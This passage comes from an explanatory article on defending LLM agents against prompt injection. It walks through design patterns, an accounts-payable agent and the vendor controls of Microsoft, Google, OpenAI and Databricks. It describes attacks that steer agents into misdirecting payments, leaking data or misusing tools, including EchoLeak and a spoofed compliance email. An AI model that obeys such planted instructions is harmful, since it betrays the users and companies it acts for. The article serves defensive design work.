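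Some agents don't need any of this. Microsoft advises developers to skip FIDES, its labelling system, if all of an agent's inputs come from one trusted source and all its outputs go to one trusted place, or if the worst the agent can do is give a wrong answer.

A useful test for a finished design is whether a model's privileges drop to those of the person whose text it is reading. A supplier may not schedule payments from the company's account, so a model that reads the supplier's invoice should not be able to either. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published this test in December 2025 in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C, its technical director for platforms research. He took it from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista.

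### Résumés, bookings and customer service

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply their patterns to ten applications, three of which show how different answers lead to different designs. The paper describes the lost utility but does not measure it.

**Résumé screening.** A résumé should affect an applicant's rank but not what the agent does next. In the simplest safe design, a model writes search queries from the job requirements, and the program returns the résumés most similar to them. No model reads the résumés, so hidden instructions have no effect, but the agent can rank only by similarity. If the developers add a feature that summarises the top candidates, a model will read those résumés and may follow instructions hidden in them. Applicants can get into that group by tailoring their résumés to the public job advertisement.

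A more flexible design uses the map-reduce pattern. A model reads each résumé separately and extracts fields such as years of experience, and ordinary code ranks the applicants by those fields. To explain the ranking, a privileged model writes a sentence with blanks, such as "This candidate has ___ more years of experience than the others," and a program calculates the number from the fields. The ranking doesn't reflect anything the fields omit, such as an unusual career that would have impressed a human reader. Applicants can still exaggerate or trick the model that reads their own résumé. A recruiter can catch this by checking the shortlist, but will probably never notice the good candidates whom inflated scores pushed off it.

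A **booking assistant** compares hotels or restaurants and makes reservations. A hotel's description might contain instructions to choose the most expensive suite or to put the user's personal data in the comments field. Calendar entries from other people can also contain instructions. The user may also be the attacker and might, for instance, ask whether a colleague has any bookings this week, claiming to be planning a surprise party.

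Beurer-Kellner et al. give the agent only the user's own access rights, which protects the colleague's calendar. The agent can see which times are free but not event descriptions. It fixes its plan before reading any external data, and a quarantined model rates how well each hotel suits the user. The agent therefore can't notice that a calendar entry is only tentative, or change its plan because a hotel's page says the restaurant is closed that week.

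A malicious description can still raise its own hotel's rating, and some bookings are expensive to cancel. For a similar travel assistant, Meta requires a person to confirm every reservation or deposit. Meta also stops the agent from visiting web addresses the agent composed itself, since these could carry the user's data.

**A customer-service chatbot.** The furniture retailer's chatbot answers questions and can file returns, cancel orders and schedule installations. Its data comes mostly from inside the company, so the main risk is the customer's message. The customer may be malicious, or an attacker may have persuaded an honest one to paste in a harmful prompt. The action-selector pattern suits this job. The program converts the message into numbers that represent its meaning, compares them with a list of permitted requests, and runs a request that is similar enough. Customers must log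 in, so a manipulated message cannot return somebody else's order.

If a model rewords the result in a friendlier tone, context-minimisation stops the customer's message from making the model add a link that leaks data. The fixed list also protects the retailer's reputation, since some customers trick chatbots into saying something embarrassing and publish a screenshot. However, the list also makes the chatbot refuse reasonable requests that its developers did not foresee, so it needs an easy way to transfer customers to a person.

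### The accounts-payable agent, assembled

The accounts-payable agent needs stricter controls than any of these because its mistakes cost money that the company may not get back. A complete version could work like this:

1. **Ingestion.** Suppliers upload invoices through a portal, and the login identifies the supplier. The program stores each file and labels its contents untrusted.
2. **Typed handoff.** A quarantined model reads one invoice and returns an order number, an amount, a due date and an expense category. Ordinary code discards any record that breaks the schema.
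3. **Supplier lookup.** The program uses the login to find the supplier's record, which contains the bank account that finance staff have confirmed.
4. **Order match.** The program compares the amount with the company's own purchase order. If they agree, it marks the invoice as approved. If not, the invoice goes to a clerk.
5. **Approval above a threshold.** A person must also approve the invoice if it takes the supplier's total for the week above $5,000. Counting the total stops a supplier from avoiding the check by splitting a bill.
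6. **Payment tool.** The privileged model calls `pay_approved_invoice` with an invoice number and a date. The tool takes the amount and the account from the database.
7. **Policy check.** Before the payment goes out, separate code confirms that the account comes from the supplier's record and that nobody has paid the invoice already. This repeats some of the payment tool's work, so one programming mistake is not enough to misdirect money.
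8. **Audit record.** The program stores the original file, the extracted values, the name of anyone who approved them, and every tool call, including blocked ones.

The system still has all three of Meta's properties, but no single model does. The quarantined model reads untrusted text but has access to only one invoice and no tools. The privileged model has tools and access to company data but receives only typed values from outside.

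This design uses language models for only two tasks. One model extracts the same few fields from invoices with many different layouts, and another interprets requests such as "pay everything due by Friday except the furniture". Ordinary accounting software does the rest. The design also makes some invoices less convenient to process. If a supplier writes "please deduct the deposit we already received", no field can hold the remark. The amounts probably won't match, and a clerk will have to read the invoice.

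### Three invoices

Suppose the company has ordered 40 chairs for $1,000. An honest supplier's invoice bills $1,000. A second version also shows $1,000 but contains hidden instructions for the agent to pay a different account and record the amount as $4,000. A third has no hidden text but bills $1,400.

| Component | Honest invoice | Hidden instructions | False amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ingestion | Accepts the file | Accepts the file | Accepts the file |
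| Typed handoff | Passes on $1,000 | **Drops the new account**, but may pass on $4,000 | Passes on $1,400 |
| Supplier lookup | Finds the account on file | Finds the account on file | Finds the account on file |
| Order match | Approves the invoice | **Stops the $4,000** | **Stops the $1,400** |
| Approval above $5,000 | Not needed | Would not apply | Would not apply |
| Payment tool and policy check | Pay $1,000 | Would have paid only the account on file | Would have paid $1,400 |
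| Audit record | Shows a normal payment | Shows a file and a record that disagree | Shows an invoice above its order |

The attempt to change the account fails because the handoff has no field for an account, and the payment tool would not accept one either. If the quarantined model ignores the hidden text, as a strong current model often would, the system processes the invoice like the honest one and the company pays the $1,000 it owes.

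The false amount passes every control that protects against prompt injection. The supplier is allowed to state an amount, the number has the right type, and the money would go to the right account. Only the order match catches it, and companies would need this control even if clerks processed every invoice by hand.

Matching an invoice to an order is not always enough. If a company orders 40 chairs and the supplier delivers 30 but bills for 40, the invoice still matches the order. To catch this, companies also compare the invoice with a record of what arrived, which accountants call a three-way match. Hidden text could exploit the same gap by making the model choose the number of a different open order from the same supplier, worth $4,000. Bills for electricity and hourly consulting often have no order with a fixed amount, so the program has to compare them with past bills or ask a person.

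An experiment in healthcare shows how much such a control can matter. *Why Trust Your Agent?* compares an application that writes medical reports with a redesigned version that limits each agent's data and tools. Attacks aimed at something outside the report, such as leaking data or misusing tools, succeeded 21.7% of the time against the original and 2.5% against the redesign. But of the 35 attacks that still succeeded against the redesign, 32 changed the reported Covid-19 diagnosis. The grouping by goal was exploratory and done after the tests, but the pattern is the same as with the invoices. The redesign limited what a misled model could reach, but the model could still put false content in the report. The paper recommends checking reports without using a language model. This is harder for a diagnosis than for an invoice, because a hospital has no equivalent of a purchase order to check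 it against.

### What companies deploy

In July 2025, Microsoft (2025) divided its own defences into two kinds. Deterministic defences guarantee that a particular attack fails even if it misleads the model. Probabilistic ones, such as filters, only make success less likely. The same division works for Google's Chrome browser, as Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, described it that December, and for ChatGPT's strictest setting, which OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) presents. With Databricks added, the main controls are:

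| Company | Fixed rules | Models, filters and prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Access rights and sensitivity labels on files; blocks on known ways to leak data through images and links | System prompts, Spotlighting, and the detector Prompt Shields |
| Google (Chrome) | Confirmation before visits to listed sensitive sites; web addresses written by the model must be known and public | A model that vetoes actions, a model that selects relevant sites, and a detector |
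| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Lockdown Mode, which switches off or limits connections to the outside | Training the model to refuse |
| Databricks | The user's own access rights, filters on rows and columns, and a list of permitted outside addresses | Detectors for injections and personal data, and tested system prompts |

Many of these fixed rules control where data can go. For consequential actions, the companies often rely on the user. In Outlook, for example, Copilot can draft an email, but the user has to send it.

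A fixed rule also protects only against the attacks it covers. Microsoft blocked leaks through images after the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported one, and then looked for variants. The EchoLeak attack still got past Microsoft's link filter and its list of approved domains. Microsoft has kept adding filters, and Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Defender for Office 365 Blocks Prompt Injections* (August 2026) reported that the company's email security service now screens messages for injections. Copilot could otherwise find hidden text in an email through Microsoft's search index.

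Chrome's agent has the hardest task of the four, because it reads arbitrary web pages while the user is logged in to other sites. Google therefore has a second model check each action that the planning model proposes. This second model receives a description of the action but not the web page, much like the judge that Xiang and colleagues proposed for changes of plan. Chrome also keeps separate lists of the sites the agent may read and those where it may click and type, so that data from one site cannot flow to an unrelated one. A model decides which sites are relevant, again without access to their content, so the boundary depends on that model's judgement. The first release simplified this design, keeping only the list of sites where the agent may both read and act.

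Chrome's agent "will try to pause" for permission before making a purchase or sending a message, which is a weaker promise than the fixed list of banking and medical sites. Parker says Google continually attacks the system with automated tests and uses the success rates to guide changes, but doesn't report them.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) says that systems for screening an agent's inputs usually miss fully developed attacks, because recognising them is as hard as recognising a lie. Its example is an email, reported by outside researchers in 2025, that looked like a follow-up to a meeting about restructuring and asked the assistant to submit an employee's details to a "compliance validation system". The attack worked half the time in testing. OpenAI recommends asking what limits a company would place on a human employee in the same position. For example,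 if software caps the refunds each customer can receive, a support worker who is lied to can do only limited damage.

For ChatGPT, OpenAI checks whether an outgoing link would send information from the conversation to a third party. If so, it asks the user or blocks the link. OpenAI says this protects only against leaks through the URL itself and does not claim that the linked page is trustworthy.

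Lockdown Mode goes further by limiting browsing to stored copies of web pages and switching off features such as Agent Mode and file downloads. OpenAI introduced it for organisations in February 2026 and began extending it to personal accounts in June. Administrators can still allow particular apps, and particular actions within them, if work depends on them. The mode removes much of ChatGPT's ability to act as an agent, and OpenAI says most users do not need it. OpenAI warns that an injection in a stored page or an uploaded file can still make an answer wrong.

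Databricks describes nine controls, six of which are ordinary permissions and network rules. Its example agent combines social media posts with customer records. The agent has the same access rights as its user, so a misled agent can reach only what that person could. It can contact only listed addresses, which leaves few places to send stolen data. To test the detectors, Databricks ran a few hundred malicious prompts from a public collection against the model Llama 4 Maverick. The detectors reduced successful attacks by more than 90%. But the prompts were not adapted to evade the detectors, and one detector, Prompt Guard 2, made no difference to the data injections that Choi and colleagues tested.

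### Official guidance

In an NCSC post, David C objects to the usual comparison between prompt injection and SQL injection because it suggests that a complete fix will come, which David C doubts. The post suggests thinking of the model as a "confused deputy", a security term for a program that a less privileged user tricks into misusing its privileges. Unlike an ordinary confused deputy, which can be repaired, a language model remains open to such tricks.

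The post recommends putting fixed safeguards in ordinary code first. Developers should assume that an attacker could gain direct use of every tool the model can call, and limit those tools accordingly. They should also mark outside text as data, which makes attacks harder. Blocking known phrases is much less useful because attackers can reword them endlessly. Companies should be wary of any product that claims to stop prompt injection. If a company cannot accept the remaining risk, the post says, the task may not suit a language model. Microsoft similarly tells its customers to expect some attacks to succeed and to give agents privileges only for as long as a task needs them.

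The NCSC post also recommends logging enough to recognise an attack in progress, possibly including everything the model reads and writes. Attackers usually need several attempts, so failed tool calls can be an early warning. In the accounts-payable system, several rejected handoffs or mismatched amounts from one supplier's login in a week would be a reason to call the supplier, even if no money had left the company.
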